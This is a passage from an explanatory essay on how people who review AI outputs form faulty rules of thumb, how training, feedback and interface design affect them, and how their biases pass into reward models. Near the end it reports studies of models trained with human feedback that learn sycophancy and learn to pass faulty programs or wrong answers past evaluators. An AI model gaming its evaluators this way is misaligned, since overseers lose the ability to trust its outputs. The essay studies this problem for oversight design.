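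The researchers tested the method on 150 online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. They used a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, so they knew which rules were correct. After nine examples, 25 of the 50 people in the trained group had written the right rules. Another 14 had written rules that were too broad (such as trusting the AI on people in general when it was good only on musicians), too narrow or about the type of question. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. With an older way of choosing examples, only 14 of 50 people found the right rules.

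The workers then answered 15 new questions without feedback, and the researchers scored each answer out of 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. The trained group averaged 58.2 and an untrained group 57.6. Training may have helped more than this suggests, because only the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Trained workers who had written the right rules averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other trained workers, but careful people probably write better rules and better answers. Even workers with the right rules sometimes broke them by letting the AI answer on topics where they had noted that it fails.

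### Rules in plain language

Half of the trained workers had written the wrong rules, so the next step was to write the rules for them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used software to find groups of cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in a sentence.

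The first description is often too broad, so the software looks for cases that fit it but don't belong to the group, and for cases in the group that don't fit it. The model then revises the description using these counterexamples. One group consisted of pictures of empty highways at night. The first description didn't mention that the roads were empty, but the model added this after the software gave it a picture of a busy street.

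In training, people judged one case from each group and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read the rule and saw how accurate people and the AI were on that group. At the end, they repeated the cases they had got wrong.

Training with written rules improved people's accuracy on one of two tasks. In that task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photos with an AI's help. They were right 77.2% of the time without training and 82.6% with it. A third group saw no written rules but practised with feedback on examples from a different method. Their accuracy was 80.4%, which was not clearly different from that of either other group, so it is unclear how much the rules themselves contributed. Reminding trained people of the relevant rule during the test did not help further.

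On multiple-choice exam questions, training had no effect (75.0% without it and 74.4% with it). The AI, GPT-3.5, was right about 73% of the time and people working alone were right only 53% of the time, so relying on it was usually a good idea. Mozannar and colleagues add that GPT-3.5 often expressed uncertainty in its explanations, so people could already tell when to be careful.

Both teaching methods require a good supply of cases with known answers. A company would also have to look for new rules after each major update.

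### Learning to wait for more cases

A team could correct rules one at a time, or it could try to teach reviewers not to make rules from a handful of cases. Tversky and Kahneman thought practice at drawing samples might help. Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022), in *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, tested a version of this idea on 100 people who had studied a life or social science.

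In each of 80 rounds, participants saw two groups of dots that stood for the results of an experiment, one group with a treatment and one without. Each group began with ten dots and doubled every two seconds until it reached 320. Participants could say at any point whether the treatment had an effect. It had none in half of the rounds, and in the rest it raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations, which is too little to see reliably in small groups. Participants saw the right answer after each round and earned money for being correct.

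Participants did better in the last 20 rounds than in the first 20. Afterwards, 38% said they had learned to wait for larger samples, and in the records they did wait longer as training went on. They were also more accurate than the others, though they had known more statistics to begin with. The others seem to have kept judging by the gap between the two averages, which is often misleading in small samples.

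However, the lesson did not transfer to other problems. Before and after training, participants took a six-question quiz on sample size, which asked, for example, whether a short or a long match gives the weaker player a better chance. They averaged fewer than two correct answers before training and did no better afterwards, regardless of how much they had improved at the dots. They also tended to give the same answer for a sample of 10 as for one of 160.

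Bishop and colleagues suggest adding explicit instruction on a range of problems and asking people to simulate a problem they have just answered. They also cite a 2021 study by Yoon and colleagues that had better results. People in that study became less willing to generalise from a few cases after receiving instruction, playing a training game or even watching someone else play it. The study used fairly obvious cases, such as predicting a child's whole football season from one match.

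Since the lesson may not transfer, reviewers should probably practise on the outputs they actually review. A team with an archive of checked outputs could let reviewers draw random batches from it and see how the error rate varies. If 20% of the outputs are wrong, about 97% of batches of ten will have error rates between 0% and 40%, while about 97% of batches of 100 will have rates between 12% and 28%. The trainer should then apply this point about batch size to the reviewers' own rules, for example by asking how many cases each rule came from.

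### Feedback on the right answer

Telling reviewers the right answer is the correction method with the best evidence, but someone has to find the right answers first. If an expert needs five minutes per output, checking 100 outputs takes more than eight hours, although the whole team can use the same 100. Seeded items are a convenient way to give this feedback during ordinary work.

The main weakness of feedback is that a reviewer who sees the right answer learns that a verdict was wrong but not why. Someone who approved a long legal answer with four citations, and then learns that it was wrong, could start to distrust long answers, citations or legal questions, and the new rule may be as accidental as the old one. Mozannar and colleagues gave people contrasting cases as well as the right answers, and half the participants still drew the wrong lessons.

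### Feedback on cue weights

A team can also use the regression weights from judgment analysis to tell reviewers which cues seem to influence their verdicts. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, many people already knew their own weights fairly well, so reviewers may learn little from this alone. They are less likely to know how valid each cue is, so the feedback should show each cue's validity next to the reviewer's use of it.

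For example, suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of answers with a citation and 60% of those without. In the team's checked sample, 82% of the answers with a citation are right, and 75% of those without. The acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points, but accuracy differs by only seven. If the reviewer judged only whether answers were right, and did so equally well in both groups, the acceptance rates would differ by at most seven points. So if the percentages are reliable, at least 13 points of the difference must come from the citation itself or from something that tends to accompany it.

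Neither Jones and colleagues nor Ahn and colleagues tested this kind of feedback, and the related evidence is mixed. The charts showing people the model's weights did not make them more accurate. The plain-language rules, which told people how accurate they and the AI were on each kind of case, helped on one of two tasks.

Giving reviewers feedback on their cue weights takes more work than giving them only the right answers, because a team needs a judgment analysis of each reviewer and enough checked answers to estimate how well each cue predicts a correct answer. If the regression identifies the wrong cue, the reviewer will try to correct a habit they don't have. A reviewer who is told that they trust citations too much may start rejecting good answers that have them, and one who tries to match the recommended weights may neglect useful knowledge that the listed cues don't cover.

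### Discussion with other reviewers

In a calibration meeting, reviewers compare their verdicts on the same outputs and try to agree on how to judge similar ones. The meeting needs no answer key and is easy to organise, but an hour with eight people takes eight hours of reviewing time. It can also reveal gaps in the guidelines, such as the two readings of the hashtag rule in the study by Shankar and colleagues.

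Discussion doesn't reliably favour the person who is right. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, some of the human advisers had to argue for the same answer they had given themselves, which resembles a sincere disagreement between two reviewers. They persuaded 56% of their partners when they were right and 43% when they were wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Correct answers had a clear advantage only when advisers had to argue against their own answer, perhaps because people argue badly for claims they think are false. Confidence isn't a good guide either. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult questions.

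A group can therefore agree on a bad rule. Suppose an answer deserves a 5. Two reviewers ignore its citations and rate it 5, but three are impressed by them and rate it 8.

| Ratings | Disagreement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting: 5, 5, 8, 8, 8 | Yes | 5.4 |
| Everyone adopts the majority's 8 | None | 9 |
| Everyone adopts the average, 6.8 | None | 3.2 |
| Everyone adopts the minority's 5 | None | 0 |

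All three outcomes would look equally successful in a noise audit. If everyone adopts the majority view, the errors have become larger and harder to find because nobody still disagrees. Meetings can also remove useful differences, such as those that helped make the five frequent ChatGPT users' majority votes so accurate.

To reduce these risks, reviewers should write down their verdicts and reasons before the meeting. The team should also have an outsider check some of the disputed outputs, and use those answers in the discussion. Afterwards, each reviewer should work alone to judge new outputs with known answers, because only a fall in errors would show that the meeting had worked.

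## Changing what reviewers see before they decide

Besides giving reviewers feedback and training, a team can change what they see before they decide. It can add an explanation, hide the AI's answer until reviewers have given their own, show the model's reasoning or evidence, or change what reviewers learn about where an output came from. Each of these changes gives reviewers new cues, and they may invent rules of thumb about those too.

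### Feature weights and similar cases

Showing reviewers an AI's explanations has had disappointing results, even though a reviewer who sees bad reasoning can reject the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of earlier experiments, reports that explanations often failed to help people follow an AI when it was right and override it when it was wrong, and in many studies made them worse at this. Explanations also rarely led to complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

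*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) is a small study that did find complementary performance. Its 26 participants, mostly with technical jobs and graduate degrees, guessed either whether someone earned more than $50,000, based on a short profile, or what someone's profession was, based on an online biography. They judged 16 cases alone and later judged the same 16 with an AI's prediction and an explanation, thinking aloud as they went.

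For half of the cases, participants saw an explanation that used bars or coloured highlights to show how much each detail counted towards the AI's prediction. For the rest, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes, so it was right on only 10 of the 16 cases.

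| Task | AI alone | People alone | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 62.5% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 62.5% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The recordings suggest three ways people come to override an AI. Some participants already had a strong view of the answer. One ignored the prediction because they knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot. Others disagreed with something in the explanation, such as the weight it gave to age. Still others noticed a sign that the prediction was unreliable.

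Feature weights, shown as highlights on the biography, seem to have made it harder for people to form their own view of the answer. One participant described scanning the pink words and then the blue ones instead of reading the text. Another said the highlights made them "think less", even when the highlighted words were uninformative. People without a firm view looked for something wrong in the explanation and, if they found nothing, tended to accept the AI's answer.

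The study's counts, added together for both tasks, show where similar cases made a difference:

| Participant's answer when alone | AI's prediction | Right in the end, with feature weights | Right in the end, with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 94% | 100% |
| Right | Wrong | 42% | 63% |
| Wrong | Right | 71% | 62% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6% | 25% |

People who could get a case right by themselves usually got it wrong when they were shown feature weights and the AI was wrong. People shown similar cases did better, mostly because of one cue, which was that the AI had also been wrong on both of the similar cases. This happened in 23 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong, and participants got 20 of them right. They got 14 of the other 55 right, or 25%, which is hardly better than the 21% with feature weights.

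"Distrust the AI if it got both similar cases wrong" is a very good rule, at least here, because the warning never appeared when the AI was right. But it appeared for less than a third of the AI's mistakes, and similar cases gave reviewers little protection against the rest. A team would also need an archive of past cases with known answers to show this kind of explanation.

The accuracy figures are rough because each task had only 13 people, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The AI was also wrong on six of the 16 cases, which makes any warning sign more useful than it would be with a system that is nearly always right. I trust the account of how people reasoned more than the ten-point gain.

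### Explanations that trigger a rule

Some participants in that study discounted a prediction whenever the explanation gave a lot of weight to gender. This rule seems sound, because a model that bases its predictions on people's gender is probably biased.

Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Texas and the University of Bayreuth had an AI predict from online biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Some explanations of the predictions highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", while others highlighted gendered words, such as "he" or "she". People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw the gendered words, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

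The rule fails because a prediction can be right for a bad reason. A highlighted "she" may reveal something about how the model works in general, which should matter to someone deciding whether to use it at all. But it doesn't show whether the model is wrong about this person, or in which direction.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of simulated parole decisions, reaches the more hopeful conclusion in its title. The researchers made up both the AI's recommendations and the explanations, so they controlled the size and direction of the bias in each recommendation. Perhaps fairness explanations help when they match the bias in the individual recommendation. The researchers warn that the result may not carry over to real systems, whose developers seldom know how biased a single recommendation is.

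Another option is to show reviewers what the AI expects to happen. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations when shown no explanation, 62.5% when shown feature weights, and 70.9% when shown predicted outcomes. A specific forecast may sound like a fact about the case, although it comes from the same model and is just as likely to be wrong.

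### Written reasons for rejecting an idea

Language models can write a fluent justification for nearly any verdict. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, led from Harvard Business School, in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 real entries to an MIT Solve innovation competition. One group worked without AI, another saw a model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw both the recommendation and the model's written reasons.

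*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators who had seen the model's recommendations agreed with them about 75% of the time, whether or not they came with reasons. Evaluators who had not seen them reached the same verdict as the model 54% of the time.

The overall rate doesn't show the effect of the written reasons. Evaluators were especially likely to follow the model's recommendation to reject an entry if they had read its reasons. In signal detection terms, they applied a stricter criterion, letting through fewer entries that a panel of four experts would have rejected but also turning down many more that the panel would have advanced.

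The study's two versions differ on how useful the AI was. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI did better than the group without it. In the newer version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. In both versions, adding written reasons increased compliance but did not improve decisions.

Lane and colleagues found that evaluators followed the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. People therefore seem to use coherence as a cue to trust the AI, but a language model can produce coherent reasons as easily as long or polished ones. An earlier report on the project, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), found that the AI's reasons swayed the subjective judgments of evaluators at every level of expertise.

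However, the four experts' verdicts are opinions, and nobody knows how the rejected ideas would have fared. A stricter criterion can also be an advantage. The researchers suggest that written reasons might suit fraud detection or quality control, where a needless rejection does less harm than a missed problem.

The same pattern appeared outside innovation contests, in an experiment on classification tasks summarised in PulseAugur's *LLM narrative explanations don't boost human decision accuracy*. Written explanations increased reliance without significantly improving accuracy, and more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at recognising correct predictions.

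### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing an AI's answer keeps reviewers from forming their own view, a natural remedy is to ask for their view before showing them the answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. Other forms make people wait for the advice or request it.

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing designs in 2021. According to Chen and colleagues, these designs made people rely more appropriately on an AI that gave explanations, but people enjoyed the work less because it took more effort.

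A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, was less encouraging. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that 48 physicians in the trial classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

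Some of the physicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This didn't improve their performance. In the final block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer can help reviewers keep their right answers, but it can also make them keep more of their wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer answering yes-or-no questions is right 70% of the time alone, and the AI's mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. When the two disagree, an open-minded reviewer keeps 80% of their right answers and gives up 60% of their wrong ones. If judging first makes the reviewer more stubborn, they might keep all their right answers but give up only 30% of their wrong ones.

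| AI's accuracy | Open-minded reviewer's final accuracy | Stubborn reviewer's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 78% |
| 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 0% | 56% | 70% |

Being stubborn helps only if the AI is right less than about 61% of the time. With a good AI it does harm, because the reviewer rejects useful corrections along with bad advice. Even with an AI that is always wrong, the stubborn reviewer can't do better than the 70% they would get alone, because when their first answer is wrong, the AI's wrong answer agrees with it and seems to confirm it.

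By this reasoning, the physicians who judged first should still have had an advantage in the final block, when the AI was always wrong. One possible reason they didn't is that the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block. Physicians who judged first had to rely on contradictory evidence, so they may have started with poor answers. Those who saw the AI's answer first may have found it implausible and listened more carefully. The gap could also be due to chance, since each group was so small.

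The mismatched cues may also have made the cases themselves harder, so it is hard to blame the AI for the whole fall in accuracy. Few real systems go from 90% to 0%. Neely notes that 38% of the participants were still in training and that the researchers call their evidence initial.

The trial still raises two concerns for anyone who runs a review process. Most of the physicians did not report a system that had stopped working, even though they knew they were in an experiment, which probably made them more alert than usual. Judging first also requires reviewers to do the whole task unaided, which loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

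Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer produces a useful record, even where it doesn't improve their verdicts. If a team stores both the first and final answers and later learns the correct answers for a sample, it can count how often the AI led reviewers to change a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse. It can't count these changes if reviewers see the AI's answer straight away, because there is no earlier answer to compare with the final one.

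### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to the user. A reviewer might reasonably check those steps and trust the answer if the steps look sound, but this is a good rule only if the reviewer can tell which steps affected the answer.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether people can tell which earlier step in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. They identified the actual influences by changing parts of the reasoning and measuring what the model then did. People picked the right step 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on the questions where people agreed most, majority votes were right only 42% of the time.

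People who read the same reasoning may agree on an explanation of how the model reached its answer, but that explanation will often be false. Nisbett and Wilson described the same problem in people's accounts of their own judgments, but here the reader supplies the plausible cause. A reviewer can still check written reasoning for visible errors, such as false statements or wrong sums. But finding none is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answer may not have depended on the steps the reviewer checked.

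### Evidence, verdicts and opposing arguments

A second AI can help reviewers by looking up facts, giving its own verdict or arguing against the output. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of help for people who were checking the factual accuracy of AI outputs. An assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. Their trust in it was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

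This fits the results on similar cases. A reviewer can test the AI's claim against a quotation from a source or a past case with a known answer, while a weight of 0.3 on "university" or a confident paragraph mostly restates the claim. *In Search of Verifiability* draws the same distinction in its title, since an explanation is useful when it lets the reader verify the answer.

Evidence doesn't remove the reviewer's own bias, though. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia and colleagues told evaluators that a model was usually but not always right, and gave them different kinds of help. In one of the two studies, people searched the web to check the model's answers and were afterwards more confident in them, even the wrong ones. People who look for support for a plausible claim usually find some, so it matters who chooses the search terms. An assistant that retrieves only supporting pages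 could do as much harm as a persuasive explanation.

In their other study, evaluators who saw arguments for both answers did better on questions that the model got wrong. Anthropic's researchers suggested something similar after their trial with analysts, and Okoone reports the same proposal from the Harvard team. But none of the methods that Recchia and colleagues tested had an overall advantage.

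The two results are compatible. If a model is right 80% of the time, raising reviewers' accuracy on its wrong answers by 10 points raises their overall accuracy by only two points. A 2.5-point drop on its right answers cancels that gain, and a good argument for the wrong side could easily cause such a drop. Showing reviewers opposing arguments is therefore most attractive where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer.

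A team also has to decide which outputs need human review. DeepMind's researchers got better results when they used the AI's confidence to choose between its rating and a person's than when they relied on either alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied the same choice in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants put less effort into checking when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment.

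Reviewers can check less and still follow the AI too little, because they can glance at a claim, form a quick opinion and stick to it. Telling such reviewers to trust the AI less would make things worse. If reviewers stop checking when the AI is confident, a team might do better to let the AI handle those cases alone, with spot checks, and send reviewers the uncertain cases without the AI's verdict.

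### Labels that name the source

Reviewers may also react to who they think produced an output. To isolate this effect, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with an obviously wrong grade. They told a random half that the grade came from a colleague and the rest that it came from an AI.

The work contained five answers, each clearly marked as correct or incorrect, and the suggested grade was always 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Teachers entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade.

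| Suggested grade | Average error if "from a colleague" | Average error if "from an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Goulas and colleagues estimate the AI label's effect on harsh grades at 0.30 points after adjusting for teachers' subjects, regions and other characteristics. That is 22% of the error when the grades carried a colleague's name. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label had no clear effect on lenient grades, although that estimate is imprecise.

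One explanation is that teachers trust a strict machine because they take strictness as a sign of competence. Teachers who rated the grader as more able did leave harsh grades further from the fair mark. But they gave those ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying the grades they had just given. The paper is also inconsistent. It reports in one place that the AI label raised teachers' opinion of the grader's ability in the harsh case, and in another that teachers rated the AI below a colleague in both cases.

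The label had its clearest effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and the rest are less certain. Still, the result is no reason for managers to assume that the staff most confident with technology will be best at catching an AI's mistakes.

When the suggested grades carried a colleague's name, the teachers' average error was about half a point larger for lenient grades than for harsh ones, a bigger difference than the label made. Many teachers seem reluctant to lower a grade, whoever suggested it. The suggested grade itself probably influenced them, since they all had the correct answers and could have worked out the fair grade by simple counting. The researchers reach the same conclusion from how the teachers' grades clustered.

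This suggests that hiding the suggested grade may matter more than hiding its source. Goulas and colleagues didn't test that, because every teacher saw a suggested grade of 5. A team could easily test it by giving some reviewers the work with a grade and others the same work without one. Hiding the source is possible only where people and AI systems produce the same kind of output, and it isn't possible with an agent, whose user always knows it is a machine.

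When reviewers can easily tell where an output came from, a team can still give them more information about the source. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, researchers warned some participants beforehand that the AI could make mistakes. Afterward, 93% of them said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. The two groups' estimates of the error rate, 24.4% and 20.5%, were not clearly different. According to the study's title, warnings reduce how much people absorb an AI's bias, and giving one takes almost no effort.

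Participants who accepted more of the AI's bad advice also tended to find it more helpful (a correlation of 0.43). Asking reviewers which design they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one. A better way is to assign reviewers to designs at random and compare how many planted errors they catch and how many good outputs they reject.

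## How reviewers' rules affect trained models, and how labels can be corrected

A reviewer who compares answers for a chatbot developer can affect more people with a bad rule than a caseworker, whose bad rule harms the cases they handle. The reward model learns from the reviewer's comparisons, so the rule can affect everyone who later uses the chatbot. Better feedback and better screens can improve future labels, but the developer must still decide what to do with the labels it already has.

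### How a rule becomes part of the score

Suppose answer A has quality q(A), and x(A) is 1 if it has a citation and 0 if it doesn't. A reviewer who is partial to citations adds β points for having one. Under the standard formula, this reviewer prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[q(A) − q(B) + β·(x(A) − x(B))]))

Grouping the terms by answer turns the bracket into [q(A) + β·x(A)] − [q(B) + β·x(B)]. A reward model that gives each answer the score r = q + β·x predicts this reviewer's choices perfectly, so training adds the β points to the score as if they were quality.

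If β is 1, an answer with a citation beats an equally good one without one 73% of the time. It still wins 60% of the time against an uncited answer that is 0.6 points better.

The next stage of training can make the effect much larger. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(k·r), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A higher k means the developer optimises harder for the score. Suppose half of a chatbot's original answers have a citation, and the answers are otherwise equally good.

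| Optimisation strength k | Answers with a citation if β = 0.2 | Answers with a citation if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 73% |
| 5 | 73% | 99% |
| 10 | 88% | over 99.9% |

A reviewer with a β of 0.2 chooses the answer with a citation only 55% of the time when two answers are equally good, a bias that is easy to overlook. But with enough optimisation, nearly nine in ten of the chatbot's answers will include a citation. Adding an invented citation also raises the chatbot's score, as long as it lowers quality by less than β.

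Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They took questions in which the user pushed for a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of several replies, generating more replies to choose from increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

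Counting how often reviewers favour agreement isn't enough to predict the effect, because strong preferences move the scores more than weak ones. Suppose an agreeing reply is compared equally often with ten corrections. It beats each of the first nine 60% of the time, but loses to the tenth 99% of the time. It wins 54% of its comparisons, yet its score is slightly below the corrections' average.

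### What reviewers and accuracy tests miss

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) examined whether a developer would notice bad labels, either because reviewers objected to them or because the reward model did badly in tests.

Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of the comparisons, they saw the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why it was better. They pointed out the swap in 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces.

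Participants didn't mention the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, but not all of these swaps changed their minds. In 21% of the 200 cases, they praised something found only in the swapped answer. In about 35%, they described the answer they had originally chosen, and in another 35% they were too vague to tell. The page showed only one answer, which made the swap hard to spot. The experiment shows that a written reason can be weak evidence even of which answer someone chose. It doesn't show that real labels are wrong, because an ordinary labelling system would already have recorded the first choice.

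For the second test, Wu took a public set of 160,800 comparisons, reversed some of the labels at random, and trained reward models on the result. Accuracy was the share of unaltered test comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred. The smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of the labels reversed, and 4.5 points with 30% reversed. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. For the smaller model, the gap halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

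Arithmetic explains most of this. If reviewers prefer one answer to another with probability p, reversing a share s of the labels changes that probability to p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. With 20% of the labels reversed, a 75% preference becomes 65%, and the gap in scores falls from 1.10 to 0.62. Accuracy doesn't change because it measures only whether the better answer scores higher, and it still does.

Random mistakes leave most rankings intact, so accuracy stays high, but they also weaken the influence of quality relative to other features, such as length. With 30% of the labels reversed, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The damage was much worse when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps instead of a random 30%. Reviewers probably rely most on their own rules in close calls like these.

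A rule that reviewers apply consistently can be harder to detect than random mistakes. If the test labels come from the same reviewers as the training labels, a reward model that learns their rule will predict the test labels better and appear more accurate.

### Models that learned to convince evaluators

The best-known evidence that this kind of training can mislead people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. They approved more of the models' work after the training, although it was hardly more often correct. Their approval rate for wrong answers about stories rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model, and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose by 18 percentage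 points.

The programming experiment shows how a rule of thumb can get into a model. In a pilot study, evaluators usually judged a program by running two or three simple tests. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated this habit by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators. The trained model then produced faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, and its code became harder to read.

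Later work has weakened the evidence from the stories. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

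The missing text can't be the whole explanation, because with the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Fluri and colleagues also reran only one of the three original set-ups and used no human evaluators. The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything.

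Both sides accept that training can reward persuasion, but nobody knows how large the effect is in ordinary training. It probably depends on how much reviewers can check. If they can't check anything, their labels reflect only their surface rules, so those rules are all a reward model can learn from the labels.

### When averaging helps

The simplest way to correct labels is to have several people judge each output and average their ratings. Suppose each reviewer's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. The sum of m errors then has a variance of m + m(m − 1)ρ. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

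variance = (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

| Reviewers (m) | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

If the correlation between reviewers' errors, ρ, is 0.3, the variance never falls below 0.30, however many people review each output. Five such reviewers reduce the variance about as much as 2.3 independent ones would. Finding five reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 would reduce it more than adding 15 people similar to the original five.

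Personal rules average out when they push ratings in different directions. If half of a team adds a point for a citation and the other half subtracts one, their average rating is right. Comparisons work almost as well, although a one-point difference in quality between a cited and an uncited answer will look like a difference of 0.8. If everyone adds a point, the average is a point too high no matter how many reviewers there are. Most teams are probably somewhere in between, with rules that vary around a shared bias, which remains even when there are enough reviewers to average out the variation.

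Many developers collect only one label per comparison. The reward model then averages reviewers' judgments, because it learns from thousands of comparisons labeled by different people. The result is similar to averaging several labels per comparison, except that reviewers who label more have more influence.

Shared errors can come from common associations, like the clinicians' belief about odd eyes, or from the way a developer organises the work. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that people who judge answers to their own questions may favour answers that repeat their misconceptions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) offers the hypothesis, so far without data, that stressful working conditions could shift a whole workforce's judgments in the same direction.

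### Weighting reviewers with the Dawid–Skene method

Averaging reviewers' labels gives good and bad reviewers equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how accurate each reviewer is without knowing any right answers. Their method starts with a guess at the answers, scores the reviewers against it, uses the scores to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle.

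Suppose five people judge eight answers.

| Answer | Gita | Hugo | Ines | Jon | Kim | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 3 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 4 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| 5 | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
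| 6 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 7 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| 8 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The full method estimates two rates for each reviewer: how often they reject good outputs and how often they reject bad ones. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each reviewer is as accurate on good outputs as on bad ones, and that good and bad outputs are equally common.

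1. Take the majority verdicts as the first guess. Gita and Hugo each match seven of the eight, so their estimated accuracy is 88%. Ines, Jon and Kim each match six, or 75%.
2. Give each verdict odds of accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy), which is 7 for Gita and Hugo and 3 for the others. For answer 1, the odds in favour of rejecting are (7 × 7) ÷ (3 × 3 × 3), or about 1.8 to 1. The chance that the answer is bad is therefore 64%, although most people accepted it.
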